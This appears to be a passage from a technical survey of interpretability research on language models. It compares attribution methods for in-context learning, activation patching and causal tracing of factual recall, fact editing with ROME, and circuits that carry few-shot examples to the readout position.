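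Ye and colleagues also had the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-27B write out its reasoning before answering. They used ten examples of the add-or-multiply task and applied the methods only to the final answer. The table shows how often the decisive example scored highest, how often it was in the top two, and what share of the total attribution went to the written reasoning.

| Method | Highest score | Among the top two | Share going to the reasoning |
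|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 10% | 20% | |
| Erasure | 11.3% | 17.4% | 82.1% |
| Gradient norm | 12.4% | 37.6% | 35.4% |
| Input times gradient | 14.9% | 29.8% | 23.0% |
| IG | 8.9% | 22.7% | 42.9% |

Erasure and IG performed close to chance. This makes sense for erasure, because once the model has worked out the rule in writing, the final answer can come from that reasoning, and hiding the original example no longer matters much. Finding the decisive example would require measuring its effect on the reasoning. The other figures are harder to interpret, since the methods give widely different estimates of how much the reasoning contributed. When Ye and colleagues used the highest token score in each part instead of the sum, the share IG attributed to the reasoning fell from 42.9% to 7.5%.

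### Why IG did badly

Ye and colleagues attribute IG's failure to its path. For a review that contains the word "excellent", the path from zero to the word's embedding might pass near "okay" and "good", and the task would stay the same throughout. With in-context learning, the prompt defines the task, and a prompt of half-strength embeddings may not define any. IG would then add up gradients from points where the model is not yet doing the task. Enguehard objected similarly to moving every word at once. Moving one example at a time would keep the task intact, but, as with Enguehard's sequential method, each example's scores would sum to the change in output from erasing that example.

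The comparison also put IG at a disadvantage. Ye and colleagues used a foil with erasure, gradient norm and input times gradient, but not with IG. A foil makes little difference to a gradient taken at the real prompt. Almost all the probability there is on the two competing answers, so whatever raises one lowers the other, and subtracting the foil roughly doubles every score. But IG starts from a blank prompt, where neither answer is likely. Both may become more likely along part of the path, and the examples' IG scores would include that shared rise. A foil would cancel it and is easy to add. Because IG is linear, the contrastive score is the IG score for the right answer minus the IG score for the foil. IG's last place in this test is therefore weaker evidence against the method than it looks.

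### Default rules

Erasure fails for a different reason. The task can't be solved reliably without the decisive example, and the models solved it, so removing that example should have a large effect. Ye and colleagues tested this by leaving the example out and measuring how often Gemma-2-2B still answered correctly, separately for the questions on which each rule was right.

| Task | Accuracy when one rule was right | Accuracy when the other was right | Did erasure work? |
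|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or distinct | 98.0% | 0.5% | No |
| Add or multiply | 34.5% | 65.5% | Yes |
| Verb or object | 100.0% | 0.0% | No |
| Tense or article | 98.0% | 2.0% | No |
| Adjective or title case | 68.5% | 31.5% | No |

In three tasks, the model almost always followed the same rule when the examples left the choice open. When this default was right, the model answered correctly with or without the decisive example, so erasure gave that example little or no credit. When the default was wrong, removing the example changed the answer. Each rule was right half the time, so a method that always found the decisive example when the default was wrong, and otherwise guessed among ten examples, would score about 55%.

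The explanation doesn't account for every result. The default was hardly stronger in the adjective task than in add-or-multiply, yet erasure worked in only one of them. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because an answer can remain correct while its probability drops from 0.99 to 0.70, a drop that erasure would register.

Part of the problem may come from measuring probabilities. Suppose the ambiguous examples alone leave a logit difference of 3 in favour of the default, and a decisive example always shifts it by 6 towards the right answer. If the default is right, the logit difference in favour of the right answer rises from 3 to 9, and its probability only from 0.953 to 0.9999. If the default is wrong, the difference goes from −3 to 3, and the probability from 0.047 to 0.953. The decisive example scores 0.047 in the first case and 0.905 in the second, despite having the same effect on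 the logits. This is saturation again, and using the logit difference would remove it. But the shift may well be smaller when an example only confirms the default, and then the example would score low on the logit difference too.

Gemma-2-2B's accuracy suggests that it uses the decisive example even when its default is right. With that example in place, it answered 99% of the linear-or-distinct questions correctly, while a model that always used its default would get only about half of them right. So replacing the decisive example with one for the opposite rule would usually change the answer, even in prompts where removing the example changes nothing. In those prompts, a score of zero correctly shows that removal has no effect, but it wrongly suggests that substitution would have none either. For this kind of question, a prompt with the opposite example would be a better baseline than a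 prompt with the example removed.

The attribution map can't show the default, because the default is a preference stored in the weights (perhaps partly from fine-tuning) and the map only scores context positions. Erasure leaves the weights in place, so it doesn't measure what they contribute, even when it removes several examples at once. Ten examples have 1,024 combinations, but if the model follows the same default on every combination, comparing them won't show how much of the answer came from the default. IG with a blank baseline divides the whole change in the output among the tokens, so it assigns any part that depends on the default to the tokens that triggered it.

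Facts stored in a model's weights cause a similar problem. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adapts an erasure method to this case by crediting the weights whenever a passage receives less than an even share of the positive scores. A passage can also receive a low share because another passage repeats it, so a low share is weak evidence of stored knowledge.

### A contrary result

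Datta, Wang and colleagues reached a much more favourable view of IG in a 2025 workshop paper, *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*. They found that IG reliably captures the influence of individual examples on a model's predictions, and that later examples generally score higher, which agrees with results from methods that don't use gradients.

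Datta and colleagues test whether the scores match each example's influence, whereas Ye and colleagues test whether the example that settles the rule gets the highest score. When the model's default is right, a low score for the decisive example may be correct by the first standard but is a failure by the second. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because erasure measures an example's influence directly and usually found the decisive example more often than IG did. In those cases IG didn't match the influence well either.

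The prompt format may matter too, since Datta and colleagues report that some formats suit IG better than others. Ye and colleagues used strings of letters, numbers and random words, blanked the whole prompt for the baseline and kept their software's default settings. A different format, a different baseline or a foil might have given IG better scores.

The way researchers measure success can also change the ranking of methods. In one common test of faithfulness, researchers keep each token with a probability equal to its attribution score, blank the rest, and check how close the output stays to the original. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that this favours methods with high average scores. If one method's scores average 0.6 and another's 0.2, the first keeps about three times as many tokens,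 and the output may stay closer for that reason alone. Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen to give every method the same average. For example, squaring scores of 0.8 and 0.4 gives 0.64 and 0.16, which lowers the average from 0.6 to 0.4. After this correction, none of the methods tested, which included IG, was consistently best in Llama and Mistral models.

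More recently, *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compared IG scores directly with the effects of removing tokens, using Gemma-4-E4B and a version of Qwen3-8B trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. On ten randomly chosen responses, the correlation was lower when the comparison included every token, probably because most tokens have scores near zero, where noise dominates. The same could happen in an ambiguous prompt when the default is right. If all ten examples have scores near zero, noise may decide which ranks first. Tests of IG on larger models are less common, partly because of the computing resources they need. *ICE* (2026), which evaluated several attribution methods, left IG out for models with 7 billion or more parameters because it needed too much memory.

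### Late examples and decisive examples

The preference for later examples could also help explain the disagreement. Datta and colleagues count it in IG's favour because other methods show it too. Ye and colleagues placed the decisive example at every position equally often, so a method that always chose the last of ten examples would be right only 10% of the time. In their results, every attribution method except input times gradient favoured examples at the beginning or end in some tasks.

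Some of this preference may come from the attribution method and some from the model. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) reports that attribution methods differ in how strongly they favour certain positions, and that IG was among the most biased in BERT. But *Masks Can Be Distracting* also found a preference for nearby context with plain gradients. That test shuffled 10 relevant examples and 40 distractors 30 times, so the examples' content can't explain the preference, but a bias in the gradients still could.

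Evidence from inside the model suggests that the preference for the latest examples is partly real, and that ambiguous prompts weaken it. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the attention heads that carry task information from the examples to the readout position, mainly in Gemma-2-2B. On ordinary tasks, these heads mostly attended to the latest examples. On ambiguous tasks, they attended more to the examples that settled the rule. In one such task, three of the ten examples were unambiguous. Those three received 61% of the heads' attention to the examples in the intact model, but only 32%, about an even share, when the researchers blocked attention between examples.

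IG could therefore correctly score late examples higher in an ordinary prompt and still fail on an ambiguous one. These heads also single out unambiguous examples more strongly after the model has passed information between the examples. An example's effect on the answer then depends partly on what the others contain, which a separate score for each example can't show.

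## Tracing a recalled fact from its subject to the end of the prompt

When a language model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", the answer isn't in the prompt, so the model must be using a fact it learned in training and stored somewhere in its weights. An attribution map would probably give "Space Needle" a high score, which is correct but not very informative, since the answer clearly depends on the landmark. Researchers want to know at which positions and layers the model retrieves the city from the landmark's name, and how information about the city reaches the readout position. Much of their evidence comes from activation patching. They call the landmark the subject, and the words "is in the city of" express the relation.

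### Three runs of the model

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the method as three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt, and the software saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes a prompt that leads to a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in the city of".
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the software overwrites one activation with its value from the clean run. The model computes everything downstream from the new value.

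If the patched run produces "Seattle", the restored activation carried enough information about the Space Needle to change the answer. Repeating the third run for every layer and position gives a grid of effects:

indirect effect = P(Seattle) in the patched run − P(Seattle) in the corrupted run

total effect = P(Seattle) in the clean run − P(Seattle) in the corrupted run

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, a total effect of 0.922. If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.40, that activation's indirect effect would be 0.399, or 43% of the total.

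Patching only detects activations that differ between the two prompts. Swapping the landmark shows where the model processes the landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that replacing "city" with "country" would instead show where the model selects which fact about the landmark to recall. Patching a component that raises the scores of all place names would have no effect in either experiment if the component behaved the same way on both prompts, even if the model couldn't answer without it.

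### Sufficient and necessary activations

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, by putting a corrupted activation into the clean run and checking whether the model still answers "Seattle". Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and they call the restoration described above denoising. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to bring back the answer in an otherwise corrupted run, while noising tests whether it is necessary in an otherwise clean run.

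The results can conflict. Suppose two components, A and B, feed a third, C, which produces the answer. Both A and B are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run.

| How C works | Restore only A in the corrupted run | Damage only A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both (A AND B) | B is still off, so nothing changes | C switches off, so the answer is lost |
| C needs either one (A OR B) | C switches on, so the answer returns | B is still on, so nothing changes |

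The same is true of B. Restoring one component at a time therefore misses both inputs of the AND, and damaging one at a time misses both inputs of the OR. The repeated record "river: M" was an OR of this kind, so erasure, which is a form of damage, missed it.

An automated search can also miss one of the inputs to an AND, where the answer needs both A and B. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes a search that restores A, finds no change, marks A as irrelevant and leaves it restored. Restoring B then brings back the answer, so the search marks only B as relevant. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes searching in both directions and combining the results.

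Heimersheim and Nanda also describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the two words together. The corrupted prompt consists of two random words. Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word breaks the completion. Restoring the neuron alone recovers the completion, because its saved value comes from a run with both words, but restoring the head alone doesn't, because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring a late activation can therefore be sufficient because it contains the results of earlier steps, so its effect doesn't show that the important computation happened there.

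### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues applied the restoring version of activation patching, which they called causal tracing, to 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. To corrupt a prompt, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens, with three times the embeddings' standard deviation. This lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average.

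They then restored the residual stream at one position and layer at a time. This had large effects at the final token in the last layers, as expected, and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Restoring the state of that subject token at layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 points, nearly half the total effect. It is a natural place to look up the fact because, under the causal mask, it is the first position that can attend to the whole name, whereas at "Space" the text could still continue with "Shuttle".

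To see which components were responsible, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of attention and of the MLPs separately. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for the MLPs and 1.6 points for attention. Attention mattered more at the final token. They also restored the residual stream at the last subject token while holding the later MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, but those from higher layers kept most of it. This suggests that the MLPs in between add something the answer depends on. Holding attention at its corrupted values made no comparable difference.

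From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLPs take in a subject's name and add stored information about the subject to the residual stream, and that attention later copies this information to the final token. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store any given fact. They found causal tracing more informative than integrated gradients for these prompts.

### Choices that change the map

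Zhang and Nanda repeated part of this work, but replaced the noise with a token swap that substituted one subject for another in 145 pairs of facts. In GPT-2 XL, the MLP effects at the last subject token had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly visible with the swap. Across different settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with the swap.

The model was not trained on noisy embeddings, so its components may behave unusually when given them. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this in GPT-2 small, in attention heads that copy a person's name to the end of a sentence. On clean prompts, these heads gave 58% of their attention to the right name. With noise elsewhere in the sentence, they gave 26% to one name and 21% to another. When a swap made the other name correct, they attended to that name instead and otherwise behaved normally.

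Even so, the peak under noise isn't necessarily an artefact. Swapping one landmark for another preserves the information they share, including that the subject is a landmark. Noise removes that information too, so some of the effect of restoring a state may come from supplying it again. Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the noise results are illusory, and for some arithmetic tasks the swap gave the sharper peak. They recommend swaps where possible, but a swap needs a suitable replacement with the same number of tokens.

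The results also depend on the measure of success. The table compares the total MLP effect at the last subject token with the total at the middle subject tokens under two measures.

| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token swap | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise as the corruption and the logit difference as the metric, the middle of the name mattered more than its end. Measuring probability can also obscure components that work against the right answer. If corruption has already reduced the answer's probability to 0.03, restoring such a component can't lower it by more than 0.03. The logit difference has no lower bound, and Zhang and Nanda generally prefer it.

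Meng and colleagues restored the MLP outputs of several neighbouring layers at once because single layers had little effect. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, Zhang and Nanda found that the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. Part of this difference can come from measuring effects in probabilities. If the logit difference between two possible answers is −6 in the corrupted run and restoring each of three layers adds 2, restoring one layer raises the probability of the right answer from 0.002 to 0.018. Three such effects add up to about 0.05, but restoring all three layers together raises the probability to 0.50. Windows also tended to give higher peaks when effects were measured by logit difference, so the layers probably interact as well. A high score for a window centred on layer 15 therefore shows the combined effect of several layers, not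 the effect of layer 15 alone.

### From the subject to the final token

Causal tracing shows which states can restore an answer, but not at which layers their information reaches the final position. To find out, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They took prompts that the model answered correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple), and stopped the final position from attending to certain tokens across windows of 9 layers in GPT-2 XL and 5 in GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters. They blocked the attention scores before the softmax, so the remaining weights still added up to one.

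Blocking the final token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, and the critical layers were earlier. This tests whether the prediction depends on the final token attending directly to the blocked tokens. It can miss information that reached the final token in layers below the blocked ones or through other tokens.

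Geva and colleagues also examined what the last subject token's state contained by the time information moved from it to the final token. They multiplied the state by the model's output matrix and took the 50 highest-scoring words, which for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Tony" and "Stark". They then measured what share of the 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Cancelling the updates from the early MLPs lowered it by about 88%, while cancelling attention lowered it by less than 30%. In prompts that begin with the subject, the subject token's state can't depend on the later words that specify which fact is needed, so it makes sense for the state to include many facts. The measure is rough, though, because the output matrix only approximates what an intermediate state contains, and a word from a Wikipedia paragraph doesn't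 necessarily correspond to a fact that the model could recall.

For 68.2% of the prompts, at least one attention layer in GPT-2 XL wrote an update to the final position in which the right answer was the top-scoring word, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The answer ranked only about 1,000th in the subject's state, so attention was selecting it from many candidates. In 30.2% of these attention updates, a head's weights linked the subject directly to the answer, which suggests that some facts are stored in attention as well as in MLPs.

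From these results, Geva and colleagues inferred that the model recalls a fact in three steps. Early MLPs add facts to the last subject token, the relation reaches the final token of the prompt, and attention then uses the relation to extract the right fact from the subject.

*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) tested the order of arrival more directly in four newer models by exchanging the final token's state between prompts. Suppose the state from a prompt about the language of France is put into a prompt about the capital of France. If the model then answers "French", the relation is already in that state. If the state instead comes from a prompt about the capital of Japan and the model answers "Tokyo", that state already contains the answer. The table gives, for each exchange, the first of two consecutive tested layers at which it worked more than 40% of the time.

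| Model | Number of layers | Relation arrives | Country or other entity arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 |

The order was the same at every threshold from 20% to 50%, although at 50% the gap in Llama-3.2-3B shrank from 12 layers to 4. Agarwal also moved the final token's state from the prompt about the language of Japan into the prompt about the capital of France. In the middle layers, this usually made the model answer "French", which combines the new relation with the old country. In late layers, the answer was usually "Japanese". So in the middle layers, the final token's state encodes the relation being asked about but not yet the answer.

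Exchanging the state at the country's position worked 90% to 100% of the time in the early layers. This was almost guaranteed, because exchanging an early state is nearly the same as typing a different country. Deeper in the model, this exchange stopped working and exchanging the final token's state began to work. The depth of that switch is more informative, and it matched the arrival layers in the table. The prompts were all short fill-in-the-blank sentences, so the timing could differ in longer texts.

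Some facts also depend on a date, such as who was president in a given year. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found two parallel routes in four models. In one, information about the year moves to the last subject token, and the fact moves from there to the final token. In the other, information about the year moves directly to the final token, where MLPs turn it into a preference for the right answer. The models used both routes for most questions, and the routes' contributions added up. This gives the MLPs at the final token a larger role than in Geva and colleagues' three steps.

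### Editing a fact somewhere else

Meng and colleagues tested their account by changing the weights of a single MLP. Their method, ROME, treats the MLP's second matrix W as a memory that returns a value when multiplied by a key. The key k comes from the last subject token, and an optimizer finds a value v that makes the model give a new answer, such as Paris for the Space Needle. ROME then changes the matrix to

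W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ,

where C describes how keys vary in ordinary text and Λ is proportional to v − Wk, scaled so that W′k = v. The formula keeps the disturbance to other stored facts small. The edits worked well, often even when the question used different words.

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing should work best in the layers where tracing finds the largest effect. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J. At layer 6, the usual place for edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

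These numbers partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for other measures of success and other editing methods. Across several methods and tasks, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most clearly related to editing success when Hase and colleagues trained the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, but it still added only about 3 points. That task closely resembles causal tracing and has little practical use.

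This refutes the idea that causal tracing shows which layer to edit. It also weakens the common practice of confirming a localization by editing the suggested component, because an edit elsewhere would often have worked too. It doesn't refute the tracing results, which Hase and colleagues still regard as good evidence that MLP outputs at the last subject token carry factual information. ROME also works better at that token than at others. Tracing finds where activations carry a fact during a run, while editing tests where a change in the weights can override it. An edit in layer 5 adds a vector that stays in the residual stream, where it can outweigh what later layers contribute.

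Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, offer a further explanation, based on 2,000 facts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They first found the earliest layer after which the subject's state no longer had to change, which was on average about layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen. They then searched for a small set of layers that was enough to process the subject. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they gave the layers outside this set activations from the same sentence about Bill Gates. Most facts needed several layers, about five in Llama and seven in Qwen, and 79% of the Qwen sets skipped at least one layer between their first and last.

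Hochman and colleagues found a different, longer set for 80% of the facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen when they let the search continue into later layers. An edit might therefore succeed at any of several necessary steps, whether or not the fact is stored there. This is a hypothesis, since the experiments changed activations rather than weights. They also don't know whether the model uses the longer sets in a normal run. The location of these sets depends partly on the experiment. In Llama, they ended at layer 14 on average when the skipped layers were given activations about someone else, and at layer 18 when those layers were given the subject's own earlier state.

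### Models without attention and models that read both ways

Mamba is a language model that replaces attention with a running state, which it updates at each token. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, repeated causal tracing on 400 facts in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters. They swapped the subject for another, such as Michael Jordan for Pelé, instead of adding noise. The same two sites appeared, so the early site doesn't depend on noise or on attention. In a transformer, the MLPs have strong effects only at the early site, but no component of Mamba showed this pattern. ROME could edit facts through several of Mamba's matrices, in a range of early and middle layers.

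Attention knockout is harder to apply to Mamba, which has no attention weights to block. Sharma and colleagues replaced the information that a token passes to all later positions with an average. This lowered the probability of the answer by up to 50% when they did it for the relation tokens in early to middle layers. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) more precisely blocked the influence of one position on another. They expressed this influence as a single product of Mamba's matrices, which plays a role similar to an attention weight, and set it to zero.

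On 672 facts, the final token depended on the subject in the late-middle layers in both Mamba and GPT-2. It depended on the relation mostly in late layers in Mamba, but in early layers in GPT-2. The two Mamba studies may still be compatible. Endy and colleagues blocked only the final token from receiving the relation, whereas Sharma and colleagues blocked every later position, so the early drop in their study may come from the tokens in between. Endy and colleagues also found an effect that remains unexplained. When they stopped the final token in Mamba-1 from using its own input in the last nine layers, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. A knockout can evidently change a model in ways besides removing the targeted information.

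Sharma and colleagues suggested that the early site exists because these models process text from left to right, so the end of the name is the first point at which they can identify the subject. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same two sites in masked diffusion models, where each position can also use the text after it, but the early peak was weaker. Left-to-right processing may therefore strengthen the early site, but it can't be the only cause. In the same study, multiplying activations by their gradients identified the same token and layers as tracing, so gradient methods don't always do worse on factual recall.

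The role of the MLPs seems to vary across models more than the position does. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models. In GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP outputs at the last subject token had large effects, as in GPT-2 XL. In Qwen models, including one trained on DeepSeek's outputs, restoring the attention outputs of the earliest layers had larger effects. But holding those attention outputs at their corrupted values hardly reduced the effect of restoring the subject's state.

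We would expect this pattern from an OR, where attention is sufficient but another component can replace it. Choe and colleagues instead concluded that their test hadn't suppressed attention enough. When they set the outputs of five consecutive attention layers to zero in a clean run, the model's top predictions contained fewer words related to the subject, which supports a role for attention. They take this as evidence that Qwen stores facts in early attention. But early attention also combines the parts of a name at its last token, and restoring the link between "Space" and "Needle" could bring back the answer even if the fact were stored in a later MLP.

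## How few-shot examples reach the final token

A recalled fact depends mainly on one subject in the prompt. In a few-shot prompt, the model has to combine several examples:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| Moldova | Chisinau |
| Georgia | Tbilisi |
| Tanzania | Dodoma |
| Germany | ? |

The final token could collect information from each example separately, or information could first pass between the examples. To find out which, researchers first mapped the connections between positions and later tested whether a few of those connections were enough to produce the answer.

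### Scoring connections instead of words

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, studied text classification. A typical prompt contains film reviews labelled "Positive" or "Negative" and ends with a review that has no label yet. In layer l, they gave the connection from position j to a later position i the saliency score

I_l(i, j) = | Σ_h A_{h,l}(i, j) × ∂L/∂A_{h,l}(i, j) |,

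with the sum running over all heads h. A_{h,l}(i, j) is the weight with which head h attends from i to j, and L is the loss, which falls as the probability of the right label rises.

Multiplying an attention weight by its gradient estimates how much the loss would change if that weight dropped to zero. With a weight of 0.3 and a gradient of −2, the loss would rise by about 0.6. If a second head has a weight of 0.5 and a gradient of +1, removing its weight would lower the loss by about 0.5. The score adds the products across heads and then takes the absolute value, which gives |−0.6 + 0.5| = 0.1. Heads with opposite effects on the loss can therefore cancel out, although taking absolute values before adding gave similar results. The score also treats each attention weight as if it could change without the others.

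Wang and colleagues then averaged the scores over three groups of connections. If p_k is the position of the k-th label and q is the readout position, the groups are:

| Average | Connections (i, j) included |
|---|---|
| Text to label | (p_k, j) for every j before p_k |
| Label to readout | (q, p_k) for every label |
| Everything else | all remaining pairs with j before i |

Each average is the group's total score divided by its number of connections. In GPT-2 XL, the text-to-label average was high in the shallow layers and then declined, while the label-to-readout average started low and dominated in the deep layers. Both were usually higher than the average for all other connections. Wang and colleagues proposed that label words act as anchors that gather information from the examples in shallow layers, and that the readout position extracts this information in deep layers.

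One test of the gathering step stopped the labels from attending to anything before them. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, doing this in the first five layers changed many predictions. Doing it in the last five layers had little effect, as did isolating random other words. The test doesn't show whether the labels needed text from their own example or from earlier ones, because it blocked both. The second label in a prompt, for instance, was also cut off from the first example. The text-to-label average also mixes the two sources.

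The evidence for the extraction step was weaker and only correlational. In the deep layers, the readout position's attention to each label predicted the model's answer with a score of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A compression experiment by Wang and colleagues came closer to a causal test. They computed the labels' internal states in advance and gave the model these states instead of the examples. With the label states alone, the model tended to predict common words such as "the". When they added the states of formatting tokens such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:", GPT-J was 55.6% accurate, compared with 56.8% with the full examples. Replacing the label states with those of random other words reduced accuracy to 31.5%, but the best of 20 random selections reached 52.3%, so the states of some other words evidently contain much of the same information.

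*Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) applied the same saliency score to LLaMA-7B, then used activation patching. In one of the tasks, the answer is 1 if a string has more than five characters and 0 otherwise. The highest scores were again on the connections from the examples' answers to the readout position. Zheng and colleagues copied the states at the answer positions into a prompt with different strings and random answers. This raised accuracy from 50% (chance) to 66%, compared with 78% for a normal prompt.

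Copying only the state at the readout position into a prompt without examples gave at most 61% accuracy. Copying the states at the answer positions worked better on four of the five classification tasks, all but the one about single digits. The answer positions therefore carry information about the rule, but on the string task, copying them recovered less than two-thirds of the improvement over chance.

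### A three-step circuit and its gaps

Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, proposed a more detailed route for text classification. In a prompt with the format "sentence: … sentiment: positive", it has these steps:

1. The colon before the label collects a summary of the example's text.
2. The label token copies this summary and combines it with the meaning of the label.
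3. The final colon, which has a summary of the new text, attends to labels with similar summaries and copies them.

This is like the river lookup, except that the match is between the meanings of two texts rather than two occurrences of a word.

Cho and colleagues looked for where the model summarizes a text by comparing its internal states with the output of a separate model designed to represent sentence meaning. For each of 512 texts, they listed the 64 most similar texts according to each model and measured how much the lists overlapped. Random lists would share 12.5% of their entries. In Llama 3 70B, the states at the colon gave the best match. The label's states matched poorly, even though the label helps to group texts of the same class. The colon therefore seems to represent the text better than the label does. The formatting tokens in Wang and colleagues' compression experiment included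 colons, so the colons may account for part of its success.

A simple classifier based on the model's internal states at layer 34 of 80 classified 84% of texts correctly, while the model's own answers were right 66% of the time. So a state can contain information that the model doesn't fully use, and similarity between representations can't show that a proposed step contributes to the answer.

Cho and colleagues therefore also cut the connections for each step. In Llama 3 8B, with four examples and an original accuracy of 68.6%, cutting them in every layer had these effects:

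| Connection cut | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Change after cutting as many random connections |
|---|---|---|
| Example text to the colon before its label | −30.6 | −1.6 |
| New text to the final colon | −28.4 | −0.6 |
| Colon to the label after it | −3.4 | −0.2 |
| Labels to the final colon | −10.2 | −0.1 |

All four cuts hurt performance more than the random ones. Removing the examples from the prompt altogether lowered accuracy by 17.9 points, while cutting the labels off from the final colon lowered it by only 10.2, so the examples must also help by other routes. Separating the colon from its label had a small effect, which suggests that this copying step is mostly replaceable.

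The largest drop, 30.6 points, is greater than the drop from having no examples, so that cut must have done more than remove useful information. It leaves damaged examples in the prompt, which may mislead the model. Cho and colleagues concluded that their circuit is the main route but that others operate in parallel. One of these leads directly from earlier colons to later ones, and cutting it caused a drop of 1.6 points.

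### Cutting everything outside the circuit

Cutting a connection, like noising an activation, tests for necessity. To show that a proposed circuit is sufficient, researchers have to keep its connections and cut all the others.

Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, did this for Gemma-2 2B on five tasks, with 3 and 10 examples. They treated every input, every output and every separator as one position, even if it consisted of several tokens. To cut the connection from position A to position B, they used a form of activation patching:

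1. They ran a corrupted prompt with random words in place of all inputs and outputs, but with the same separators and number of tokens, and saved the keys and values at A.
2. They ran the original prompt and used the saved keys and values for A only when B attended to it. Other positions still received A's original keys and values, and B kept its original query vector.
3. They did this in every layer and every attention head at once.

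For example, let A be "Tbilisi" and B the readout position. After the cut, the readout position gets information from a random word in place of "Tbilisi". Information about "Tbilisi" could still reach it through "Dodoma", unless the researchers also cut the connection from "Tbilisi" to "Dodoma" or from "Dodoma" to the readout position. The attention weights still add up to one. The cut removes information about the words but not about the format, since the corrupted prompt has the same separators.

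Bakalova and colleagues first kept only the connections that earlier work had emphasized. In this parallel circuit, information flows from each input to its own output, and from all the outputs and the new input to the readout position, so the examples can't exchange information. They then added connections between examples and selected a circuit for each task. The table shows accuracy with 10 examples.

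| Task | Example | Full model | Parallel circuit | Selected circuit | Connections added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | mousse → mousse | 100% | 96% | 96% | None |
| Present to past | give → gave | 99% | 93% | 94% | Between neighbouring inputs and between neighbouring outputs |
| Person to sport | Kasey Keller → soccer | 91% | 80% | 87% | Same |
| Country to capital | Malaysia → Kuala Lumpur | 88% | 41% | 80% | Same |
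| Capitalization | mousse → Mousse | 99% | 55% | 97% | From each output to all later outputs |

The parallel circuit kept at least 85% of the full model's accuracy on three tasks but less than 60% on the other two. With the added connections, every circuit kept at least 90%. With 3 examples, the selected circuit for capitals fell slightly short of that threshold, with 79% accuracy compared with 90% for the full model. Each test used 100 prompts, so differences of one or two percentage points mean little.

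Bakalova and colleagues chose the circuits by their accuracy in the 2B model, which could make them look better than they are. But with 10 examples, the same circuits kept at least 90% of the accuracy in Gemma-2 9B and 27B. How much exchange between examples mattered varied with model size. On capitals, the parallel circuit alone reached 78% in the 9B model and 80% in the 27B model, close to the full models' 90% and 89%. On capitalization, it reached only 16% and 34%, even worse than in the 2B model.

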